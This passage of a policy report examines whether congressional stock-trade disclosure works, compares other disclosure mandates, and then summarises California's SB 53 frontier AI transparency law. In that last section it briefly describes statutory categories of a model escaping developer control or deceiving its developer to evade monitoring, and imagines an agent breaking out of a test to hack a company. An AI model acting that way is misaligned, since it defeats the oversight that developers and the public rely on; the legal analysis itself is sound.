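Disclosing a trade can cost a member money if copycat investors move the price before she has finished trading. But if she has already bought everything she wants, she gains when others follow her, so she has a financial reason to report quickly. Chen and Sacerdote's evidence also suggests that most members have little valuable information to protect. Profit is therefore a poor general explanation for delay, though it could matter for a leader building a large position over several weeks.

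Many more members face embarrassment. *Congressional Stock Trading Severely Undermines Public Trust and Compliance with the Law* (Rady School of Management, 2025) reports on a study of more than 1,000 Americans, in which reading about congressional stock trades reduced participants' trust in Congress and their willingness to obey the law, regardless of party. The loss of trust concerned Congress as a whole, so it doesn't show how many votes an individual member would lose. But an election opponent can use a single bad trade in an advertisement.

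The evidence on elections fits embarrassment much better than profit as a motive for delay. A good stock tip is worth the same whether or not an election is near, but a damaging headline does the most harm just before one. Members in close races, who have the most reason to worry about losing votes, delayed more. If this is why they delay, they clearly care who reads the reports, as Brandeis's followers would predict. But some of them responded by changing when they reported a trade instead of deciding against it.

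Late filing is a poor way to avoid embarrassment for the rest of the election cycle, because journalists look for late reports and write about them. NOTUS wrote about Case's dividend reinvestments, worth less than $8,000 in total, only because they were reported late. A member who wanted to avoid attention would do better to file on paper on the 30th day, when she would owe no late fee and appear on no list of late filers. Many of the unreadable filings follow that pattern. Doubling or tripling the late fee would not affect them, but the compulsory electronic filing that Congress dropped in 2013 would have ended the practice.

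## Who uses the reports, and with what result

Anyone can read a trade report once it is online, but only some readers can create trouble for the member who made the trade. Reporters can publicize the trade and ask the member to explain it. Watchdog groups can file a complaint, as the Campaign Legal Center did in 2021 over Representative Tom Malinowski's missing reports, but other members of Congress decide the outcome. Researchers mostly publish averages, which embarrass Congress as a whole more than any one member. An election opponent can do the most damage, but only in a close race. Nancy Pelosi, whose household's trades probably attract more attention than any other member's, won her San Francisco seat with more than 80% of the vote in both 2022 and 2024.

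Other readers use the reports to make money, so they need members to keep trading. Websites such as Capitol Trades and Quiver Quantitative turn the reports into searchable tables, and some apps let customers copy a member's trades automatically. Two funds launched in February 2023 under the tickers NANC, after Pelosi, and KRUZ, after Senator Ted Cruz. The first was set up to buy stocks that Democrats report, and the second to buy stocks that Republicans report.

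### Three members and their elections

The Daily Beast, a news site, reported Senator Kelly Loeffler's stock sales on 19 March 2020, eight weeks after the coronavirus briefing. Under the rules before 2012, she would not have had to disclose her 2020 trades until after she left office, so voters learned of them while she was in office because of the STOCK Act's deadlines. She said outside advisers had made the trades. In April, before the Justice Department had finished its inquiry, she and her husband announced that they would sell their individual stocks and move the money into funds. This is good evidence that publicity alone can change a member's conduct, though it did so only after the sales.

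Loeffler won about 49.0% of the vote in a runoff on 5 January 2021 and lost her seat to Raphael Warnock. The other Republican senator from Georgia, David Perdue, had also drawn criticism for his trades, and lost the same day with about 49.4%. A third Republican on the ballot, the utility regulator Lauren McDonald, had no trading scandal and won with about 50.4%. If the trades explain the whole gap between the two senators and McDonald, they lost the Republicans two seats and control of the Senate.

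The trading accusations probably don't explain the whole difference between McDonald's result and those of Perdue and Loeffler. McDonald's race drew little attention, while the Senate candidates had to answer for the president's claims of election fraud and for a dispute over $2,000 relief cheques. Perdue led Jon Ossoff by almost two points in November, after Ossoff had attacked his trades in a televised debate, so something else must have changed by January. Doug Collins, a Republican rival, used the accusations against Loeffler in the first round, and she still finished about six points ahead of him.

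Malinowski, a New Jersey Democrat, is a weaker case. Business Insider reported in March 2021 that he had failed to disclose dozens of trades on time. He blamed a broker who traded without consulting him and moved his investments into a blind trust. His Republican opponent, Tom Kean Jr., made the trades an issue in 2022 and won by 2.8 points, after losing to Malinowski by 1.2 points in 2020.

New Jersey had redrawn Malinowski's district since his narrow win, cutting Joe Biden's 2020 lead there from about 10 points to about 4, and the national House vote had moved about 6 points towards the Republicans. Together, those shifts would have turned his win into a loss of about 11 points, but he lost by only 2.8. The result therefore gives no sign that the trades hurt him. This is a crude calculation, since he was a sitting member with strong fundraising. The trades could still have reduced his vote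 margin by a point or two, which might have mattered in a race that close.

Mike Garcia sold up to $50,000 of Boeing shares in August 2020 but reported the sale late, after an election he won by 333 votes. A report before the election would have changed the result if it had led 167 of his voters, about one in a thousand, to switch to his opponent, Christy Smith.

Nobody can know whether a timely report would have persuaded voters. Smith's campaign would first have had to find it, link it to the committee's report on Boeing and pay to publicize it. Garcia won again in 2022, by more than six points, with the sale already on the public record. He lost in 2024, after the sale had been in the news, but so had many other issues. His case is better evidence that missing a deadline can help a candidate than that disclosure loses votes.

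### Whether copying members pays

Copycat investors can restrain a member only if they move prices, and the evidence from the House suggests they mostly don't.

*Trading on the Hill* tracked 5,225 stock purchases that House members disclosed between January 2020 and December 2024, from the day of disclosure rather than the day of the trade. Over the next 20 and 40 days, the stocks did significantly worse than expected. A portfolio that copied every purchase trailed a three-factor benchmark by 40 basis points a month after trading costs, or $40 a month on $10,000, although that estimate is only marginally significant. The shortfall came mainly from Democrats' purchases, while copying Republicans' purchases roughly matched the benchmark.

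These are averages over all House members, and leaders' trades are a small part of the total, so the results are compatible with Dinerstein's finding that copying leaders' trades was profitable.

Disclosure can move prices when the person disclosing is famous enough. *The Buffett Effect* (Smolinski and Saridevi, 2026) compared 24 funds run by well-known managers, such as Warren Buffett and Bill Ackman, with 24 similar funds run by little-known managers. It ranked the managers' fame by Wikipedia page views and news mentions. Stocks rose more after a well-known manager disclosed a new position, and copying the most famous managers beat the benchmark for months without a later reversal. The gains coincided with more trades by small investors, but not by larger ones.

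A few members of Congress are as famous as those managers, but the comparison is weak for two reasons. Famous managers usually became famous by picking stocks well, so their followers may be learning something. The effect was also strongest in small companies that few analysts follow, while members of Congress tend to own very large ones. A few thousand people copying a purchase of Amazon shares will hardly change the price, so copycats do little to police members' trading.

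### From reports to bills

The reports have had a slower effect through the people who compile and analyze them. Volunteers and companies turned the filings into datasets, economists used the data to measure returns, and journalists used it to find embarrassing trades. Legislators then cited the economists' and journalists' findings. Ossoff, for example, attacked Perdue's trades, won his seat, and in January 2022 introduced a bill with Senator Mark Kelly that would require members to put their stocks in blind trusts.

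Proposals for a ban predate those scandals, going back to at least the 2017–2018 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. House Democratic leaders published a bill in September 2022 but never held a vote on it. According to ABC News' *House passes bill that would ban members from buying stock* (2026), Bryan Steil, the sponsor of the bill that passed on 22 July 2026, called it the first congressional trading ban to reach a vote on the House floor.

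The House passed Steil's Stop Insider Trading Act, H.R. 7008, by 232 to 198, with 13 Democrats in favour. It would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual stocks, or options and similar contracts based on them. They could keep what they already own and sell it after giving public notice. The text introduced in January, the House of Representatives' *Stop Insider Trading Act* (2026), requires the notice to state the planned date and number of shares, which is more exact than the broad value ranges in today's reports.

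The ban's penalties would be much larger than the $200 late fee. A member who broke the ban would owe $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any profit, and could not pay it from campaign or office funds. Suppose a member illegally buys $50,000 of stock and makes $8,000. If the ethics committee catches her, she gives up the $8,000 and pays another $5,000; otherwise she keeps the profit. She would come out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 62%. The ban still depends on somebody finding the trade, and a member who breaks it is unlikely to report the trade herself.

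### Objections to the Stop Insider Trading Act

Critics of the bill mostly object that members could keep their stocks. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, argued in Roll Call's *How curbing Congress’ stock-trading took a partisan turn* (2026) that a member who keeps her shares has even more reason to vote in their favour. He eventually voted for the bill because he didn't want to kill the effort. Public Citizen, which published Holman's favourable study of the STOCK Act, opposed the bill in *Senate Quashes Johnson’s Congressional Insider Trading Ruse* because it would let members keep their stocks.

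The sales rule would not have stopped the trades that caused the most outrage. A senator who attended the briefing on 24 January 2020 could have filed a notice that afternoon and sold between 31 January and 7 February, before the market peaked on 19 February. Advance notice is still a stronger form of disclosure than a report 45 days later, because the public would have seen the notice before the crash and other investors could have sold before the senator did. But the January text lets members withdraw notices as often as they like, so they could file notices routinely and decide later which ones to use.

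The ban has other gaps. It would begin 180 days after the bill became law, so sitting members would have about six months to buy whatever they wanted to keep. It exempts the same funds as the STOCK Act does, so a member could still buy a publicly traded fund of chipmakers. It also exempts trusts whose trustee is independent of the family, which could include the trust linked to Ro Khanna's wife, depending on that trust's terms.

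Democrats also objected that the bill left out the president. ABC News noted that Donald Trump's latest disclosure report showed more than 21,000 trades by his advisers in one year, many in companies with business before his administration. Republicans then attached an unrelated photo ID requirement for voters, which ensured that most Democrats would oppose the bill. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who supports voter ID, said he wished his party had kept the two measures separate, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026).

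### The Senate vote and the December bills

The bill failed in the Senate on 30 September, when a motion to begin debate won 53 votes to 47 but needed 60 (Roll Call, *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate*, 2026). A stricter Senate bill led by Josh Hawley, which would also ban ownership, had still not reached the floor.

House Republicans tried again after losing the midterm elections. According to Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, Steil reintroduced his bill as H.R. 11142, but party leaders pulled it from a planned vote on 1 December because some of their own members thought it too weak. Three days later Republicans published a wider version, with a vote expected the following week.

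| | Steil's bill, July 2026 | Bipartisan bill, September 2025 | Republican bill, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying individual stocks | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Stocks already owned | May keep, or sell after 7 to 14 days' notice | Must sell within 90 days of taking office | May sell after at least 7 days' notice |
| Officials covered | Members of Congress | Members of Congress | Members, president, vice president, Supreme Court |

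Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, has promised that House Democrats will then pass a comprehensive ban, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these bills, and members could still buy any stock.

### Fourteen years without a ban

Supporters of disclosure can point out that the reports supplied most of the material for this argument, from Loeffler's sales to Wei and Zhou's estimates. Trump's reports let Democrats put a number on his trading, and the December bill covers him. Reports also seem to affect how members vote. Several of the 13 Democrats who backed Steil's bill were in tight races, and Seth Magaziner, who opposed it, told Roll Call that such members find it hard to vote against anything labelled a trading ban.

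Sceptics can also point to Elaine Luria, who as a Democratic representative from Virginia rejected a ban in 2022, saying the STOCK Act was enough. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warned about this substitution of disclosure for stronger rules. By 2026 Luria was campaigning to return to Congress and supported a ban. Her case doesn't show how many others reasoned the same way, or whether those who changed their minds did so because of the reports or because a ban had become popular.

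The recent failures also support the sceptics' suspicion that Congress did not lack evidence. In late 2025 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, started a petition to force a vote on the bipartisan bill. It stopped at 84 of the 218 signatures it needed, after Democratic leaders began demanding that any ban also cover the president. Luna blames Jeffries, who says that serious reform would start at the White House. Neither side disputed the facts about members' trades, and the same was true in September, when the Senate debate was mostly about voter identification.

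Better data could not have settled those disputes, though it may have made a ban harder to oppose openly. In November 2026, more than half of voters called corruption crucial to their vote for Congress, a larger share than for the cost of living, according to an Associated Press voter survey reported by ABC News. The question covered government corruption in general, so the answers may reflect the president's business dealings more than stock trades in Congress. Any ban that includes the president will also need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

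## Evidence from other disclosure mandates

Studies of other disclosure mandates can help where the evidence on Congress is weakest. Some mandates cover only part of an industry or one region, which leaves a comparison group, and some produce disclosures whose readers can cost the discloser money.

### Corporate insiders

Company insiders are the closest match to members of Congress. Directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed US company must report their trades in its stock to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the reports. Until August 2002, reports were due by the tenth day of the month after the trade. In an example from CNN (2002), a chief executive who sold shares on 2 July didn't have to report the sale until 10 August, 39 days later. Members of Congress may wait about as long today. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the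 Enron accounting scandal, cut the limit for company insiders to two business days.

Insiders mostly complied with Sarbanes-Oxley. Franzen, Li and Vargus (2013) found in *The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on the timely disclosure of restricted stock trading* that the disclosure delay fell from 24 days to 2 for trades in restricted stock, which the owner can't freely resell. The trade publication Compliance Week reported that insiders disclosed the overwhelming majority of more than 77,000 trades on time in 2004, and hundreds late. Even 1,000 late reports would be only 1.3% of the total, whereas members of Congress reported 13% of their trades late despite a much longer deadline.

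Company insiders also have more to fear from their reports than members of Congress do. If an insider buys 1,000 shares at $20 in March and sells them at $26 in June, the company can recover the $6,000 profit, whether or not she had inside information. This rule covers any purchase and sale less than six months apart, while members of Congress may keep their short-term profits. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if it doesn't act, so their lawyers have a reason to search the reports for such pairs of trades. The SEC can also fine insiders who file late.

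Two-day reporting made the reports more useful to investors. Brochet (2009) found in *SOX and Insider Trades* that before the new deadline, a company's shares gained 0.59% more than expected in the three days after an insider reported a purchase. Under the new deadline, they gained 1.89% more than expected. An insider who wants to keep buying therefore pays more once her first report is out. Copycat investors mostly fail to create this deterrent in Congress.

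The evidence on sales is less clear. Prices fell by 0.28% after a reported sale under the old deadline and by only 0.11% under the new one, although the reaction became stronger after Brochet adjusted for pre-planned trades and the risk of lawsuits. More importantly, insiders became less likely to sell just before their company's shares fell or its earnings disappointed analysts, which suggests they used inside information less.

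Brochet attributes the change to faster reporting, but the study's design has the same weakness as most studies of the STOCK Act. Every domestic insider came under the two-day rule at once, and the same law made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. After Enron, an executive might have avoided a suspicious sale even if she still had 40 days to report it.

Faster reporting didn't eliminate insiders' advantage. White, a researcher at Arizona State University, summarises the consensus as insiders beating the market by about 3% to 4% a year, and says that enforcement and shareholder lawsuits keep the advantage from being larger. The SEC prosecuted only 34 insider-trading cases in 2024, according to *Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025). But the agency can search the reports electronically for late filings and for clusters of trades around major news. Jaeger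 and his co-authors compared the dates of 2.9 million reported trades and found two groups of relatives who consistently traded together. Researchers couldn't easily do the same with scanned congressional reports.

### Pre-arranged trading plans

Insiders found a way to trade on information while reporting on time. Since 2000, SEC Rule 10b5-1 has protected executives who arrange their trades in advance. An executive who sets up a plan while she has no important nonpublic information can defend the trades that follow, even if she has learned bad news by the time they happen.

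The original rule set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and trading under it. An executive who suspected a bad quarter could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday. She could also keep several plans and cancel whichever turned out badly. A Wall Street Journal analysis in 2022 found that insiders made about a fifth of their sales within 60 days of adopting a plan. Those sellers made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months.

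In December 2022 the SEC required executives and directors to wait at least 90 days after adopting a Rule 10b5-1 trading plan before making the first trade under it. It also banned overlapping plans, made insiders certify good faith, and required companies to disclose when insiders adopt or cancel a plan. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, studied 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Many insiders now sell between 90 and 120 days after adoption, soon after the waiting period ends.

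Insiders' timing also got worse, as the SEC intended. After the change, share returns following a plan sale were 1.9 percentage points higher over 30 days and 6.3 points higher over 180 days than before it. On the median plan sale of about $335,000, the 180-day difference is roughly $21,000 in losses that the seller no longer avoided.

Market conditions could explain some of this, because the S&P 500 fell by about 25% during 2022 and rose for most of the later period. Kim and his co-authors therefore compared plan sales with insiders' other sales, and found that the timing of the other sales also got worse, but by less. They repeated the tests with different benchmarks, and the main result held.

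Insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan made far fewer plan sales and about as many other sales as before, so they mostly stopped selling through plans instead of moving those sales elsewhere. Critics had warned of such a move, and the plans' share of all sales did fall, from 52.5% to 50.3%. These insiders' sales outside plans still tended to come before price falls. Prices also became somewhat less efficient at the companies the rule affected most, possibly because of the rule.

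This is better evidence for restricting conduct than for disclosing it. Insiders had been reporting these sales within two days for twenty years, and the abuse continued until the SEC imposed a waiting period. Disclosure still does little about cancellations. An executive who expects good news can cancel a planned sale, and investors learn of it only in the company's next quarterly or annual report. Share prices tended to rise after the cancellations that Kim and his co-authors studied.

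The same package also sped up the reporting of stock gifts, which provides a cleaner test of fast reporting. Insiders used to have a long time to report these gifts. For a gift to charity, the tax deduction depends on the share price on the day of the gift, so a donor could wait and then claim to have given the shares on the day the price was highest. If 10,000 shares peaked at $50 and later fell to $44, backdating the gift to the peak would add $60,000 to the deduction. Earlier studies had found that prices typically rose until the reported date of a gift and fell afterwards. Once insiders had to report gifts within two business days, the fall disappeared.

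### Mine-safety records

Mine owners have long had to send safety information to a federal agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes it online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their citations and injuries in their financial reports. They must also file a separate notice whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. All of this information was already public, so any effect must have come from putting it where investors would see it.

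Hans Christensen and three other economists compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the extra reports reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The mines also became 0.9% less productive, which suggests the owners made real changes.

Investors seem to have provided the pressure. When an imminent danger order appeared in a company's SEC filing as well as on the agency's website, the company's shares typically fell 1.4 percentage points more than when the order appeared on the website alone. Mutual funds also cut their holdings by more than twice as much, and funds that market themselves as socially responsible reacted especially strongly.

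A mining disaster is the main rival explanation. In April 2010, three months before the Act became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% and productivity falls by 11%. If companies that file with the SEC owned more of the nearby mines, the study's estimate of the effect of disclosure could include improvements that the explosion caused. But the disaster should also have frightened local owners that don't file with the SEC, and comparing the two groups removes any effect they shared.

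Companies could also have reported fewer injuries without preventing any, because the operators supply those numbers. The fall in citations is harder to dismiss, since government inspectors issue them. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study counted citations per hour of inspection, so less frequent inspections wouldn't explain the fall.

The SEC's 2022 changes had a similar effect on stock options. Companies now have to list options they grant executives shortly before or after major news, although investors could already work out the timing from existing reports. Kim and his co-authors found that companies made fewer such grants afterwards. They found no sign of abusive timing before the change, so companies probably cut back to avoid looking suspicious.

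### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grading is the best-known success of disclosure, but that success is now much less certain. Los Angeles County introduced its grades in January 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grading their model of a well-designed policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted grading, including New York City and South Korea.

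*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) checked Jin and Leslie's result on illness using hospital records from 1983 to 2009, rather than only 1995 to 1999. The longer records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so its admissions had no similar peak to fall from. When the paper applied the original method to the Southern California counties that had not introduced grades, it found the same "effect".

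Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York City. The supposed benefit also appeared everywhere in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. Investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch, and the state responded with stricter egg safety rules, which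 would have reduced illness across the region.

The salmonella explanation is much more convincing, and it removes the best evidence that grades made people healthier in Los Angeles. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners, so restaurants may well have become cleaner. But higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner restaurants than a drop in illness would have been, because inspectors might have become more generous once a grade could drive away customers.

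The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Food Safety Magazine reports that after the city required restaurants to post grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But this again compares one city with one surrounding region, and the Los Angeles case shows how easily something other than the grades can cause such a difference.

### Surgeons' report cards

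Disclosure can also make outcomes worse. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent.

The state's risk adjustment can use only what appears in the records, and surgeons know more than that. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones, each with a true risk of 12% that the state's formula puts at 8%. The formula predicts 2.6 deaths, but on average the surgeon will have 3, so she looks about 15% worse than she should. If she turns the 10 very ill patients away, she will look exactly average without being any better at surgery.

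*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened. Most earlier studies had looked only at people who had bypass surgery, so they missed patients whom surgeons refused. This study looked at about 1.77 million elderly US heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, because hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack. It used patients' hospital costs in the year before their heart attack to measure how ill they had been, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

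Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier on this measure than those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons operated on more heart attack patients, but the whole increase came from people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital costs rose too.

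The death rate among bypass patients, which is close to the figure the states published, fell by about one percentage point, so the report cards alone would have made the policy look effective. But in an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons had admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

Dranove and colleagues found some benefits, as teaching hospitals began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients. They warn that their data end within four years of the first report cards, too soon to show whether weak surgeons eventually improved or stopped operating. When they used only three neighbouring states for comparison, they still found harm to sicker patients, but the increase in costs was no longer statistically significant.

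Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* by comparing hospitals within New York. In the year after the state identified a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's total. The lost patients were mostly the healthier ones, which doesn't fit the idea that these hospitals were turning away difficult cases. The hospitals' adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8%.

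Some of that improvement was probably luck, because a hospital is more likely to receive a bad rating after an unusually bad year, and the next years will usually be better even if nobody changes anything. Researchers also disagree about whether badly rated hospitals lost patients. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that neither good nor bad ratings changed New York hospitals' market share, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*.

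Dranove and colleagues have better evidence than Cutler and his co-authors on whether patients suffered, because only the Dranove data include people who never had the operation. Both studies could still be right, if badly rated hospitals improved while surgeons across the state became more cautious about risky patients.

Surgeons may also improve without any pressure from patients. *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) found that surgeons in Pennsylvania responded four times as strongly to learning how their results compared with other surgeons' as they did to the effect on profits. This supports the idea that a mandate can teach the people who report. It is less relevant to stock trading, because a member of Congress learns little by reporting a trade she already knows about.

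### What the cases have in common

| Mandate | Time until the public can read it | Who can respond | Who controls the underlying record | Effect on conduct or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company insiders' trades | Two business days | Investors, shareholders' lawyers, the SEC | Brokers | Fewer sales before bad news, but no comparison group |
| Safety records in mine owners' financial reports | Promptly for the worst breaches, otherwise quarterly | Investors | Inspectors for citations, owners for injuries | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
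| Restaurant grades in Los Angeles | When the restaurant displays the grade | Diners | County inspectors | Higher inspection scores, effect on illness doubtful |
| Surgeons' results | Up to about three years | Patients, referring doctors, hospitals | Surgeons choose which patients enter it | Sicker patients did worse |
| Congressional trades | Up to 75 days | Voters, ethics committees | Brokers | Senators reported fewer trades, cause unclear |

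Fast reporting matters most when the insider benefits from a delay. A donor with months to report a gift could choose its date in hindsight, which a two-day deadline prevents. A member of Congress who reports late may likewise keep a trade hidden until after an election. Surgeons in New York still cared about their ratings even though the state did not publish its 1999 surgical results until September 2002.

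Making a disclosure easy to read is not enough to change behavior. Almost anyone can understand a letter grade in a restaurant window, yet the evidence that grades prevented illness in Los Angeles has mostly not held up. In the mines case, it mattered more that the information reached people who could act on it. Fund managers had apparently overlooked safety records on a government website, but sold shares when the same facts appeared in documents they already read. This weakens the argument that the searchable database Congress abandoned in 2013 would have changed nothing because members' reports were already online. But members of Congress don't depend on any particular readers of their trade reports the way a mining company depends on investors.

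The surgeons cared about the people who read their ratings, which made the problem worse, because turning away a sick patient was an easier way to improve a rating than becoming a better surgeon. Mine owners could not choose which breaches an inspector wrote down. Members of Congress have less control over what they disclose than the surgeons did, but more than the mine owners. A broker records each trade, so members can't easily falsify its date or price. But they decide when to report it and whether to do so on paper, and nobody routinely checks their reports against the broker's records.

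## What the frontier AI transparency laws require

AI developers set their own safety rules, test their own models and write up the results, with no equivalent of the broker who records a stock trade by a member of Congress. California, New York and Illinois have made parts of this compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that the states' more demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

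California's SB 53 came first, taking effect in January 2026, and the other two states copied most of its definitions.

### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), counts later training toward that total, so a model that takes 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train and another 0.4 × 10²⁶ to refine is over the threshold.

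The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue qualifies if its parent company has $450 million. But a new company could raise billions and train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework, as long as its revenue stayed below that limit. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

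The laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk. In all three states, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
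- escape the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside this definition.

### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

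Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks.

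Using a model only inside the company doesn't count as releasing it. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

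### What only officials can read

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The state must instead publish anonymised totals in an annual report, beginning on 1 January 2027. An incident reported in February 2027 would first appear in the report due in January 2028, without the developer's name. Customers and investors can't punish a company for an incident they don't know about, so the pressure that worked on mine owners would have to come from the frameworks, the release reports and the press.

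Officials can't easily check what they receive either. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't expressly let it inspect a model or demand the blacked-out passages. The Attorney General could presumably obtain those passages in a lawsuit. Singer and colleagues, however, describe the law in their Carnegie report as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims.

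### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
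- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt. If terrorists killed 40 people with a chemical weapon that a model had helped them build, the developer could argue that the attack fell below the threshold of 50.

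If an AI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone, the incident could count under these laws only as deception. The developer itself would first judge whether the agent had deceived it, whether the test was designed to provoke that behavior, and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

### Duties to describe and duties to follow

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. For example, a large developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but it could comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside testers. However, the developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. Stanford's criticism that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" is therefore too harsh.

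This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to hire outside testers before every release breaks the law if it skips them once, while one that promises only to consider hiring them can comply without ever hiring any.

Under the 30-day rule, a developer could also drop a promise, release a model under the weaker framework and explain the change up to 30 days later.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks either. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

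### Whistleblowers and fines

Outsiders would struggle to discover that a company had ignored its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, she wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

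These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem outside her job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

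Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under SB 53. New York and Illinois also reserve their main fines for large developers.

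### New York and Illinois

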